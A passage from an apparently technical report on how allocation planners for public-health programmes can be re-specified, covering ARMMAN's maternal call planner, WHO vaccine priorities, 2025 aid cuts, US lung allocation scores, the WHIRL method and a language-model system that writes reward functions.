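Making pill-taking the planner's goal would require new states and transition probabilities, and a single survey can't provide them. An easier compromise would be to give extra weight to weeks when the messages cover supplements. Each mother's state would then have to include her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age, but ARMMAN already records both. This compromise would still rely on the assumption that listening in those weeks leads mothers to take the pills.

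More than two years after SAHELI went into regular use, ARMMAN introduced a new measure, a survey it had designed with researchers at Google. ARMMAN used the survey to judge the calls, but the planner continued to maximise listening.

### Vaccine priorities in a pandemic

An emergency can change several parts of the problem at once, and then change them again. WHO (2020) issued its first vaccine roadmap on 20 October 2020 and updated it on 13 November. The ranking depended on supply, with one list for the first 10% of a country's population, another for the next 10% and a third for coverage up to 50%. Health workers at high risk of infection came first. With more vaccine, a country could move to the next list, so a planner could have treated growing supply as a larger budget without changing its goal.

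The July 2021 revision changed the groups themselves. WHO moved pregnant women into the second stage in response to new evidence, and added the cargo crews. Its advisory group on immunisation had met on 29 June, 17 days before publication.

WHO also considered measuring success by years of life lost instead of deaths. This would give a young person's death more weight, but WHO concluded that the ranking by age would hardly change. It cited an American estimate that people aged 65 to 74 were 90 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as people aged 18 to 29. If a death in the younger group meant 55 lost years of life and one in the older group meant 15, the younger death would get nearly four times the weight, far too little to offset a ninetyfold difference in risk. WHO kept deaths as the measure, partly because the public would understand it more easily. In a pandemic like that of 1918, which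 killed many young adults, the choice of measure could have changed which age group had priority.

By January 2022, 48% of the world's population had completed a first course of vaccine, and countries had to choose between boosters and first doses. WHO (2022) now divided people into four priority groups. Within a group, first courses came before boosters, but boosters for people at high risk usually came before first courses for people at low risk. To follow this advice, a planner would need new states that record how many doses a person has had and how long ago, because the value of another dose depends on both.

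It would also need a constraint, because WHO advised against offering first doses to lower groups until the higher groups had been offered theirs, except where vaccine would otherwise go to waste. A moderate weight can't guarantee that order, but a bonus larger than the highest index of anyone in the lower groups can. Engineers would have to exclude people who had already had their doses, or the bonus would make the planner keep sending them more.

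The revision of 30 March 2023 reduced the four groups to three. WHO (2023) explained that vaccine was no longer scarce, that more than 90% of people in most countries had antibodies from vaccination or infection, and that the Omicron variant was causing less severe disease on average. Countries now had to justify further doses by their cost-effectiveness, as for any other vaccine. Healthy children and adolescents became the low-priority group. WHO cited a British analysis in which preventing one hospital admission took 11,000 to 76,000 vaccinations among older children and adolescents, compared with roughly 500 to 1,000 among people over 60. Schools had also reopened, which removed one earlier argument for vaccinating children.

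Engineers could reproduce the new order by lowering the weight on healthy children, but most of the change belongs in the transition probabilities. A dose had become less likely to prevent a severe illness, while children's health mattered as much as before. If engineers update the probabilities, the planner will move children back up as soon as new estimates reflect a more dangerous variant, whereas a lowered weight would keep them down until somebody raised it. A lower weight does suit the reopening of schools, because reopening removed a benefit that the programme had been counting.

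WHO updated the roadmap again on 10 November 2023 to simplify the vaccination schedules. From late 2020, major revisions came 6 to 14 months apart. The January 2022 version appeared only two days after the advisers' final meeting, though a working group had been preparing it since October. Governments decided whether to follow WHO's recommendations and chose their own age limits, so two countries using the same planner could have needed different reward functions.

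### The aid cuts of 2025

Donors cut health aid abruptly in early 2025. In March and April, WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices, and more than 70% reported disruptions to health services. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, had to reduce grants it had already awarded. In May, it announced that its board supported shifting money towards lifesaving services (Global Fund, 2025). The grant reductions came to $1.43 billion, about 11% of the money committed for 2024 to 2026, according to Devex. Some countries lost a larger share. South Africa's allocation fell by 16%, from $479.5 million to $402.4 million (Daily Maverick, 2025).

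A smaller budget alone is the easiest of these changes for an index planner to handle. A person's Whittle index doesn't depend on how many others the programme can help, so the ranking stays the same and the programme stops earlier in the list. If ARMMAN had lost 16% of its 1,000 weekly calls, health workers would have phoned the first 840 women. With decision-focused learning, a large cut would be a reason to train again, because the budget affects which errors matter during training.

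In practice, though, cuts usually change the goal too. The Global Fund's *GC7 Programmatic Reprioritization Approach* (2025), issued in June for the current grant cycle, ranks HIV services. Treatment comes first, including care for tuberculosis and advanced HIV disease, followed by finding people with HIV who are not on treatment, and then preventing new infections. For malaria, it suggests concentrating seasonal preventive drugs on children under five in the areas with the most disease and the worst access to care, and giving urban areas lower priority. For mosquito nets, it suggests dropping low-burden areas and many urban ones from mass campaigns, while still supplying pregnant women and young children there through routine clinics.

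Those changes affect planners in different ways. Choosing between treatment and prevention determines how much money each service gets, so for a planner that allocates visits within one service, only the budget changes. Favouring children under five changes the weights inside a malaria planner. Protecting the supply of nets for pregnant women everywhere is a constraint, because the protection is meant to apply even where another use of the nets would prevent more cases.

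The Global Fund advised countries not to revise their grant targets, so that staff could concentrate on delivering services. This was sensible for the staff, but it left the official targets unchanged even though priorities had shifted. A planner rewarded for meeting those targets would have kept pursuing the old priorities. By September, the Global Fund's *Updated Guidance on GC7 Reprioritization Revisions* (2025) reported that some countries had added or deleted whole interventions in changes they filed only as budget revisions.

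The cuts can also reduce the information available to a planner. The Global Fund proposed stopping or pausing new health surveys, and acknowledged that some countries might test HIV patients' viral load less often than WHO recommends. A planner that used viral load as a patient's state would then have to use older test results when the programme needed to allocate resources more carefully.

In July 2025, WHO added a method for ranking services in *Sustaining priority services for HIV, viral hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections*. Its example rule puts a service in tier 1 if it scores high on both cost-effectiveness and equity, in tier 2 if it scores at least moderate on both, and otherwise in tier 3. A highly cost-effective service that does little for equity can therefore fall into tier 3, which couldn't happen if countries added the two scores together. WHO also warned that a service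 in tier 2 or 3 may still be essential for particular groups, such as sex workers or migrants. A planner built on the general tiers would need an exception for each of these groups.

Donors and the Global Fund set the size of the cuts within months. Countries then decided what to keep, through national committees of governments, affected communities and other partners. The pressure remained a year later. In July 2026, WHO warned that progress could stall and leave millions of people without prevention, testing and treatment (UN News, *HIV, hepatitis, STI gains at risk as funding falls, WHO warns*, 2026). WHO's *Global health sector strategies on HIV, viral hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections* (2026) lists funding disruptions among the factors that can quickly undo earlier gains. A programme that re-ranked its services in 2025 may well have to re-rank them again.

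### Requests that researchers invented

Much of the research on re-specification uses changes that no programme is known to have made. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, imagine a manager who wants to favour elderly patients in flu season or reach more people in rural areas. Another of their examples is a slight preference for "elderly patients" in a programme that phones pregnant women. Researchers also invented the 16 prompts used to test the Decision-Language Model.

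One of Jain and colleagues' test commands, a request to favour high-risk mothers, came from the staff interviews. Others, such as moving calls from Marathi speakers to speakers of other languages, were meant to reflect ARMMAN's goals more broadly, but there is no record of the charity asking for that change in its deployed planner.

Invented requests can test whether a method follows an instruction, but they are easier than most of the documented cases because they usually name one group and leave the budget, states and transition probabilities unchanged. A method that handles them well can change weights, which would have addressed the staff's complaint at ARMMAN but only some of the changes that vaccine and HIV programmes went through.

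| Change | Case | How fast it came | Who decided | What it alters in a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people count for more | ARMMAN staff's complaint about risk | Over years, with no documented change to the deployed reward | ARMMAN staff raised it | Weights |
| The programme moves, or local conditions change | WHO's separate vaccine rankings by level of transmission | In the next weekly update when transmission rose, after 28 days when it fell | WHO advised, governments decided | Weights and transition probabilities, sometimes states |
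| A new measure of success | ARMMAN's survey of new mothers | More than two years after SAHELI's launch | ARMMAN, with researchers | States and transition probabilities |
| An emergency | WHO's vaccine roadmaps, 2020 to 2023 | Major revisions 6 to 14 months apart | WHO advised, governments decided | All five parts |
| A funding cut | HIV and malaria programmes in 2025 | Within months | Donors and the Global Fund set the cuts, countries re-ranked services | Budget, then weights and constraints, with less data on states |
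| Invented requests | Flu-season and language prompts | No real timetable | Researchers | Mostly weights |

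## Setting new weights by hand or learning them from an expert's corrections

The simplest way to give a planner new weights is to set them by hand. Anyone can then read and debate them, though it may be hard to predict whom they will help. Lung transplantation in the United States shows that this difficulty can arise even when a public body runs simulations beforehand and monitors the results.

### Points for a donated lung

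The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which American patients get offers of donated lungs. Its old rules sorted patients into classes, and generally put those with the same blood type as the donor ahead of those with a different but compatible type. On 9 March 2023, OPTN replaced the classes with a score out of 100. Whenever a lung becomes available, software scores every compatible patient, and offers go to the highest scorers first. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) gives the weights at launch, and *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (OPTN, 2025) gives those in force since May 2026.

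| What earns points | Maximum, March 2023 | Maximum, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected survival over a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| High expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
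| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance from the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

This planner has no reward function or transition probabilities. The points go directly into the ranking, so they add the same amount to the score of everyone who qualifies, like the bonus for a call in a restless bandit.

Some of the weights came from past decisions. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical model of choices to ranked lists from the old system, to find a points formula that would approximate those rankings. Valapour and colleagues report that this kind of analysis led OPTN to give 15% of the score to the three biological factors. OPTN's lung committee wanted simulations before it decided the weights for urgency, survival after a transplant and distance.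 In *Changes in Lung Allocation*, Lease (2021) explains that a weight of 10% on distance produced the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions, and that deaths were more sensitive to the weight when it was above 10%.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the committee a tool for comparing such options. *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* describes a forerunner of their approach, in which the designer picks the criteria and fairness constraints and a computer looks for a points system that fits them. For lungs, *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a combination of machine learning, simulation and optimisation that lets policymakers explore the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. A committee could ask, for instance,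 how many extra deaths on the waiting list it would have to accept for shorter flights. In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) intended the tool for everyone with a stake in the policy, whatever their technical training.

Any error in the simulations behind a tool like this carries over into the tool, and the simulation the committee relied on for blood type had a serious error.

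### How patients with blood type O lost out

Patients with blood type O can generally accept only type O lungs, which come from about half of donors. Type O lungs, however, suit patients of every blood type. The old preference for identical types had kept most of these lungs for type O patients, and the new score replaced it with a few points for being hard to match. If x is the share of donors a patient cannot accept because of blood type, the formula at launch was

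points = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99.

The committee chose such a steep curve to reserve most of the points for patients who can accept hardly any donors. Blood type nominally made up 5% of the score, but no blood type rules out more than half of donors, and at x = 0.5 the formula gives only 0.455 points.

The committee had considered giving it more, but held back because a 2021 simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data for OPTN, predicted that transplant rates for type O patients would rise under every option tested. Extra points seemed likely to put the other blood types at a disadvantage.

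In the first three months, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while patients of every other blood type received more. Type O patients' share of all transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. SRTR then found that its simulation had mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the predicted gain for type O came from transplants between incompatible blood types.

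To repair the score, the MIT team corrected an older version of the simulator and ran it with different weights and curves. Separately, SRTR took the ranked lists from March to July 2023 and re-sorted them under each proposal. It assumed that the patient in the same position on the list would accept the lung. That method uses recent data, but it can't account for any change in how often hospitals accept offers.

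The committee's leaders went through 11 ways of assigning the points and passed six to the full committee. Two of these set type O's points by how urgent patients had recently been when they got their transplants. The committee dropped both because the numbers would soon be out of date and it would be "chasing" solutions. Of the rest, one spread the points in a straight line, which gave type B 3.8 points and type A 1.4, but raised the estimated median distance between the two hospitals to 467 nautical miles. The winner gave type O the full five points and used a curve:

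points = 5 × (25^(x/0.5002) − 1) / 24.

Dividing by 0.5002, the exact share of donors who are incompatible with type O patients, puts those patients at the top of the scale. The estimated distance was 409 nautical miles.

| Blood type | Donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.00 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.24 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.30 |
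| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The points for type O rose elevenfold while the official weight on blood type stayed at 5%, so someone reading only the list of weights would miss the change.

The repair was quick for a national policy. The monitoring report reached the committee in July, and a two-week public comment period began on 24 August. According to the final notice, OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the board approved the change on 22 September, with an expected start date of 27 September.

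The revision partly worked. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that type O patients received 218 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting before the revision and 263 after it, about the same as under the old rules. But the rate for all patients had meanwhile risen from 281 to 327. In October 2025, the committee reviewed two years of data, which showed that every blood type had gained compared with the old rules, but type O had gained least (OPTN, 2025). In new simulations that varied the weight on blood type from 0 to 50%, a higher weight narrowed the gap without closing it, and total deaths on the waiting list stayed stable. The committee planned a second revision.

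### A weight meant to change behaviour

OPTN's board told the committee to make the list easier to follow before returning to blood type in that second revision. The federal agency that oversees OPTN had documented that more lungs were going to patients out of turn because the organisations that recover organs were skipping parts of the list. The rise coincided with the new score, under which the median distance a lung travelled doubled from 192 to 385 nautical miles.

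The committee looked at three ways of favouring nearby hospitals. All three cut the simulated travel distance by around 100 nautical miles, but also slightly reduced transplant rates for children, and perhaps for the shortest patients. OPTN (2025) recorded on 17 November that 12 members voted to change nothing until they had more data. The committee then had to name a fallback, and nine members chose the option that raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15%. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure. It took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent.

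All the other weights fell by the same proportion, so they stayed the same relative to one another. The board also adopted a new distance curve, which made distance matter more than the increase from 10% to 15% would have on its own. Under the old formulas, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one whose hospital was 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, nearly twice the maximum for blood type.

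The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) objects that the board overruled its own medical experts and took points away from patients' medical characteristics, without asking the public first. The American Society of Transplantation supports the aim, but its comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* notes that the proposal gives little information on how much of the skipping the 2023 score caused.

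The simulations could not settle this, because the simulator did not separately model lungs placed out of turn. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that designers of allocation policies often overlook such problems, which arise because hospitals and recovery organisations have their own aims and adapt to each new rule. The risk is smaller for ARMMAN, because a mother gains little by changing her listening habits to get a phone call. But its health workers could also skip names on a list that seemed wrong to them.

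### A hand-written reward that reached a third of its group

The effect of hand-set weights is harder to predict in a restless bandit, because the planner combines them with each mother's transition probabilities before ranking the mothers. Jain and colleagues tried the obvious response to the ARMMAN staff's complaint about calls to low-risk mothers. They gave every low-risk mother a reward of 0.3 whether or not she was listening, and kept the default reward of 0 or 1 for high-risk mothers.

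A low-risk mother has no weight in deciding whom to call, though 0.3 could be misread as meaning she counts 30% as much. Her index is proportional to the gap between her rewards in the two states, which is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Her index is therefore zero whether or not she is engaged, however well she responds to a call. She adds 0.3 to the planner's total reward every week, and a call can't raise that amount.

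To count a low-risk mother at 30%, the programme would have to give her 0 when she is silent and 0.3 when she is engaged. By the scaling rule, a low-risk mother like A would then have an index of 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.23. A high-risk mother like B, whose index is 0.33, would come before A, but A would still come before a high-risk mother who barely benefits from calls.

Jain and colleagues wanted the planner to give low-risk mothers low priority, and the reward achieved that. But in 60 simulated runs, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers never got a call. Under rewards learned by the researchers' own method, only seven had no chance of one.

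The index explains this too. All 597 had the same reward, so only their transition probabilities separated them. Each week the planner calls the 71 mothers with the highest indices. A mother who starts listening usually drops down the list, while one who stays silent remains near the top. A mother whose index is low in both states is never called. If all 710 calls over the ten weeks went to high-risk mothers, the 209 who had any chance of a call received about 3.4 each.

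A planner told to maximise listening among high-risk mothers ought to call the ones who respond best, repeatedly if that helps. The researchers also wanted the calls spread evenly, but the reward didn't include that. SAHELI's later minimum wait of 12 weeks between calls to the same mother would have achieved much of that, since 710 calls without repeats are enough to reach all 597 high-risk mothers. Jain and colleagues also tried only one hand-written reward, so their test doesn't show that a better one, perhaps combined with a minimum wait, would fail.

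### Working backwards from corrected records

With their own method, WHIRL, the manager doesn't have to write any rewards. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's decisions. Stewart and colleagues did something similar when they looked for the weights implied by old lung lists. Weights learned from past decisions reproduce the old priorities, so when a programme has a new priority, WHIRL changes the records before learning from them.

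A manager looks at a summary of who got calls over the past ten weeks, broken down by income, education, language and so on, and gives an instruction such as "move calls from these mothers to those". For each week in the records, the software finds the mothers in the first group who got a call and those in the second who did not, and moves calls from one to the other at random. Random choice avoids adding any preference that the manager did not express. Since each pass gives a different result, the software can produce as many edited records as needed.

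WHIRL then looks for rewards under which a planner would probably have made the decisions in the edited records. Like decision-focused learning, it uses a soft call list, which gives each mother a probability of a call. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

Eval(R) = Σ log π(a | s; R),

where the sum runs over every edited record, week and mother. Here a is the decision about that mother (call or no call), s is the state of all the mothers that week, and π is the probability that the soft list gives to that decision when the rewards are R. The full likelihood also contains the probability of each mother's next state, log P(s, a, s′). WHIRL drops this term because it doesn't depend on the rewards.

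Every reward starts at zero. In each round, the software computes the indices and the soft list, and works out how a small change in each reward would alter the likelihood:

dEval/dR = dEval/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dR.

WHIRL then uses gradient ascent, moving the rewards a small step in the direction that makes the edited records more likely. The first two factors of the gradient have counterparts in decision-focused learning, but WHIRL adjusts the rewards and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. The last factor is easy to compute because the index is a linear function of the rewards. Raising the reward for engagement by 0.1 raises the index by about 0.078 for a silent mother like A and by about 0.033 for B.

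Suppose the only call in the old records went to A and the edited records give it to B. Gradient ascent will raise B's reward for engagement and lower A's until B ranks above A. Since both rewards began at zero, A's reward for engagement may end up below her reward for silence, which taken literally means it is better if she doesn't listen. The published objective allows this. The ranking may be what the manager asked for, but the rewards don't measure how much each mother matters.

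Also, many sets of rewards produce the same list. This is harmless as long as the programme uses only the list.

Finally, the software simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards, and shows the manager how calls and listening would differ. If the manager approves, the planner switches to the new rewards. If not, the manager gives another instruction and the process repeats.

Earlier methods for inverse reinforcement learning treat all the mothers' states as one joint state, so the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of mothers. In Jain and colleagues' tests, two of these methods became unusable with more than six mothers. WHIRL handles each mother separately, so its computation per step grows only in proportion to their number. On invented problems with 50 to 200 arms, it needed three records to learn rewards that led to a nearly optimal policy. Those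 records came from a planner of the same kind with a known reward, and WHIRL had the true transition probabilities, but neither condition is guaranteed when the input is a manager's instruction.

### What moved in the simulations

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues used ARMMAN's 2021 records of 2,127 mothers. They gave WHIRL several instructions and ran 60 simulations of the following ten weeks for each one.

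| Instruction | Change in calls | Change in listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk mothers | +18% for high-risk mothers | +0.3% |
| Move calls from Marathi speakers who listened last week to speakers of other languages who did not | +9% for mothers silent last week | +0.5%, for those who had listened in one of the last two weeks |
| (same instruction) | +16% for speakers of other languages | +0.4% |
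| Move calls from highly educated women with their own phone to less educated women using a relative's | +25% for less educated women | +0.4% |
| (same instruction) | +54% for women without their own phone | +1% |
| Move calls to mothers with a larger a01 − p01 | +260% for those mothers | +11% |

So WHIRL can turn an instruction into a different call list, but the effect on listening is tiny in every case except the last. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether an increase of 0.3% differs from zero.

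So few calls can be expected to have only small effects. Even at the pilot trial's rate of about 0.4 weeks of engagement saved per call, all 710 calls in ten weeks would add about 280 weeks to a total of 21,270, or 1.3%. Moving some of those calls from one group to another cannot do much more. To get a group to listen noticeably more, a manager needs more calls or more effective ones.

The last instruction differs from the others because it favours women for whom calls work, which explains the larger gain, but it doesn't specify who matters more. The default planner already accounts for a01 − p01, though with the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, how long a mother keeps listening once she is back can easily outweigh it. The 11% covers only the favoured mothers, and the results table doesn't show whether listening rose overall.

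In another test, the planner had a three-week memory and therefore eight states. The manager's instruction was to move calls to mothers who had heard nothing for three weeks or were close to that point. Mothers who had missed only the latest week were supposed to lose calls, but they received more. Jain and colleagues suggest that WHIRL had learned to avoid the state these mothers would enter if they missed another week. Giving them more calls is a sensible way to prevent long silences, but it contradicts the instruction, and a manager would have to look closely at the simulation to notice.

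### What the edited records assume

When the software moves a call from A to B, it leaves the record of what happened afterwards unchanged. Suppose A got a call in week three and was listening in week four. In the edited record, she came back without a call, which had a 10% chance under the transition probabilities used earlier, compared with 50% if she was called. B appears to have had a call that did nothing, because the record still shows how she behaved without one. Every later week in the record then starts from states that the edited decisions might not have produced.

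The term log P(s, a, s′) does not affect which rewards fit best, so dropping it does not cause this problem. Without it, though, WHIRL does not detect how implausible an edited record has become. One could instead simulate each week again after moving the calls, using the same transition probabilities as the what-if step. The mismatch probably affects few states in any one week, since there are only 71 calls a week among 2,127 mothers, but it accumulates among the women whose calls have moved.

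A more important assumption is that the manager doesn't care which women in the favoured group get the calls. Averaged over many edited records, random moves spread the calls about evenly among them, whereas the planner's indices favour those who respond best. To reproduce the even spread, WHIRL has to give the largest rewards to the women whom calls help least. If A and B are both high risk and both silent, they get calls equally often only if their indices are equal, which requires B's reward for engagement to be 2.4 times A's. That ratio offsets the difference in how the two respond to calls and doesn't reflect B's needs.

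This probably explains much of the fall in the number of high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, from 388 to seven. Jain and colleagues wanted an even spread, which may well be right for a charity. But the planner's purpose was to choose the women who respond best, and round-robin calling achieved little in the pilot trial. A manager who asks for "more calls to high-risk mothers" may not realise that the method will favour these calls regardless of whether they work. It can't do even that fully, because no reward can raise the index of a woman for whom a call does nothing.

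When WHIRL learns from the manager's corrections, it also treats the calls the manager left alone as expert decisions and counts them equally. In the test that moved at most 30 of the 71 weekly calls, at least 41 still reflected the old planner's choices.

### Mothers who enrol later

WHIRL learns a separate reward function for each mother, which for 2,127 mothers and two states means 4,254 numbers. This design makes sense for the use Jain and colleagues intended, which was to apply the new rewards to the same mothers from the eleventh week onwards. In a programme that keeps enrolling women, new enrolees would have no reward function until they had a record and WHIRL was run again.

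ARMMAN's planner takes a new mother's transition probabilities from her cluster. It could similarly give her the average learned reward of mothers with the same risk score. But those rewards partly compensate for how each woman responded to calls. The average for a high risk score would keep some of that compensation, so it could be wrong in a district where women with the same score respond differently. Even for the original mothers, the rewards would go out of date whenever the programme re-estimated the transition probabilities.

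A safer version would learn one weight per risk score from the start. This adds one factor to the gradient chain, for how each weight changes the individual rewards, and reduces the numbers to fit from 4,254 to four. A manager could read all four weights, dispute them as patients and doctors have disputed the lung score, and apply them to a woman on the day she enrols. This version would not spread calls evenly within a group, so the programme would still need a rule such as the minimum wait. The published tests do not include it.

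## Having a language model write the new reward

With WHIRL, a manager has to name the mothers who lose calls and the mothers who gain them. A manager could more easily state the new priority in a sentence and have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write the reward function. Behari, Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this and tested it on ARMMAN's data in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024). The language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a planner on each, and the language model picks the one whose simulated results fit the request best. The reward is a formula based on age, income and other registration details, so unlike WHIRL's rewards it also covers women who enrol later.

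### From a sentence to a call list

A person only has to supply the request. Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests, including "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The software adds a numbered list of yes-or-no facts about each mother, such as whether she is aged 31 to 40, speaks Hindi or uses her husband's phone. It also adds instructions for writing a reward as one line of Python code, with a worked example.

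Google's Gemini Pro then writes two candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the software trains a new policy network of the PreFeRMAB type, using 500 simulated steps per mother. It then simulates the finished policy and works out how the engaged weeks divide among groups:

share of group g = engaged weeks in group g / engaged weeks of all mothers.

The resulting table, called a state-feature distribution, lists the shares by age, income, education, language, phone ownership and preferred calling time. Gemini Pro receives the request and the tables for both candidates, and picks the better one. The winner goes into the prompt for a second round, in which Gemini Pro writes two more candidates and chooses again. Behari and colleagues call this feedback "reflection". Each request takes four training runs, one for each candidate.

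In a published run for the request about the oldest mothers, the first candidate gave each engaged week a weight of 7 for women over 30 and 3 for everyone else. The second gave 2.1 for women over 40 and 0.1 for everyone else. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of engaged weeks under the first candidate and 31.7% under the second, and Gemini Pro picked the second. (Women of that age should be very rare in a programme for pregnant women and new mothers, so the age labels in the simulated data may well be unreliable.)

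The table is easy to read, but it contains only shares, so the favoured group's share can rise either because its members listen more or because everyone else listens less. It also reports each characteristic separately. Another request asked for a slight focus on middle-aged Marathi speakers. Under one candidate, women aged 31 to 50 had 84.0% of engaged weeks and Marathi speakers had 83.1%, so women who were both could have had anywhere from 67% to 83%. Under the other candidate, the range was 65% to 82%. The language model had to choose between the two using a table that didn't show which did more for the women in the request.

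### How much is "slightly"?

Behari and colleagues judged the results against a reference reward they wrote for each request, which they kept hidden from the language model. The reference for the oldest mothers is shown below with the published examples of the system's output. As before, s is 1 in an engaged week and 0 otherwise.

| | Reward | Weight of the oldest | Weight of others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
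| Reference | 0.1s + 2s × oldest | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Generated without reflection | 0.6s + 0.4s × oldest | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Generated with reflection | s + 0.2s × oldest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The request is for a slight focus, but the reference reward makes one engaged week of an older woman worth 21 of anyone else's. Most managers would probably find the generated rewards closer to what they asked for. In the earlier example, mother B needs 2.4 times mother A's weight to get the call. If B is in the oldest group, she gets it under the reference reward but not under either of the generated rewards.

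All 16 reference rewards have the same form, with a weight of 0.1 for everyone and an extra 2 for the favoured group. The worked example in the published sample prompt uses the same numbers. It also matches "older" to the oldest age band, which is the right answer for the request above. A language model that copied the example and swapped in the right group would match the reference perfectly. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the language model can pick the group, and gives little evidence of whether it can choose a sensible weight.

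### What a score of 0.93 means

The simulation used seven weeks of records from 7,668 mothers, 20% of whom had received at least one live call. Any estimate of how a call would affect the other 80% has to come from other women's records. Behari and colleagues repeated every test with 200 random seeds. Each run drew 48 mothers, so a typical run would have included few or no members of small groups.

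They scored each policy by the total it earned under the reference reward, R, compared with calling mothers at random and with a policy trained on the reference itself:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random).

| Policy | Average score over 16 requests |
|---|---|
| No calls | −0.06 |
| Random calls | 0 |
| Default reward | 0.57 |
| Generated reward, without reflection | 0.87 |
| Generated reward, with reflection | 0.93 |
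| Reference reward | 1 |

The paper's detailed results give slightly lower averages of 0.85 and 0.92 for the generated rewards. With reflection, the generated rewards beat the default on all 16 requests and reached at least 0.90 on 11 of them. The old planner, which did not take the request into account, already achieved more than half of the possible improvement over random calls. This is plausible, because choosing women who respond to calls also helps the responsive women in the favoured group.

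Dividing by the gap between random calls and the reference policy makes the 16 requests comparable, but it hides the size of the effect. Suppose random calls earn 100 points and the reference policy earns 110. A score of 0.57 then means 105.7 points and a score of 0.93 means 109.3, a difference of about 3%. If the reference policy earned 200 points, the same two scores would be 36 points apart. In WHIRL's simulations, moving calls between groups usually changed a group's listening by 1% or less, so a small difference is quite possible here too.

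The score also reflects little of what happens to women outside the favoured group, because the reference gives their listening little weight. The main chart reports interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. A charity would make a change only once, so it would want to know how bad an unlucky run can be.

Reflection helped on average, with a statistically significant gain on 8 of the 16 requests. The largest gain was for women who wanted evening calls and had registered through a non-governmental organisation (NGO), where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Reflection did harm on two requests. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.92 for favouring both the youngest and the oldest, and from 0.94 to 0.87 for morning calls to NGO-registered women. Behari and colleagues tested only for improvement, which gave p-values of 0.999 and 0.985 for these two requests. Testing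 for harm instead would give 0.001 and 0.015, so the drops are unlikely to be chance.

In the first of those cases, the published examples suggest that the result went wrong because reflection made the weights more extreme, even though it improved the choice of age bands. The reward written without reflection favoured every band except 31 to 40, with weights 3.5 to 5 times as large as for that band. The reward written with reflection correctly favoured only the youngest and oldest bands, but gave them 101 and 141 times the weight of everyone else.

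### Requests with more than one meaning

The vaguest of the 16 requests asked the system to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and slightly favour the women affected. Behari and colleagues had in mind women who use a husband's or relative's phone. For this request, precision (the share of facts in the generated reward that also appear in the reference) was 0.04 without reflection and 0.06 with it, so about 19 out of 20 facts were not in the reference.

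The published examples show how the language model guessed. One reward favoured women who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or wanted evening calls. In another run, the language model chose a reward with these weights for an engaged week:

- 1 for everyone
- 5 extra for women aged 10 to 20
- 4 extra for women aged 21 to 30
- 3 extra for Gujarati speakers
- 2 extra for women who used a relative's phone other than their husband's

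Women in their twenties accounted for about 85% of the engaged weeks in that run, so most of the extra weight went to a group that included nearly everybody. The rejected candidate favoured women over 30 who used someone else's phone, so it ignored most of the women concerned.

The state-feature distributions could not reveal either mistake. Women without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of engaged weeks under the rejected candidate and 66.2% under the winner. A manager who looked only at these shares would have thought the two policies were nearly identical, but anyone who read the code would have questioned its reference to Gujarati.

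Vagueness doesn't explain all of the low precision. A plainly worded request to favour "women who do not own their own phone" had the same reference reward, and its precision was only 0.07 without reflection and 0.11 with it. This is probably because the list contains one fact for "the woman owns the phone", and code that favours everyone for whom it is false picks out the right women using a fact that the reference reward doesn't use. The request's score of 0.97 supports this explanation. Precision measures whether two formulas use the same facts, which matters less than whether they favour the same people.

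Even the vague request scored 0.92 with reflection. Behari and colleagues suggest that the generated rewards used facts that correlate with phone ownership. A programme shouldn't rely on that correlation, because women who want evening calls may mostly own a phone in one district but share one in another.

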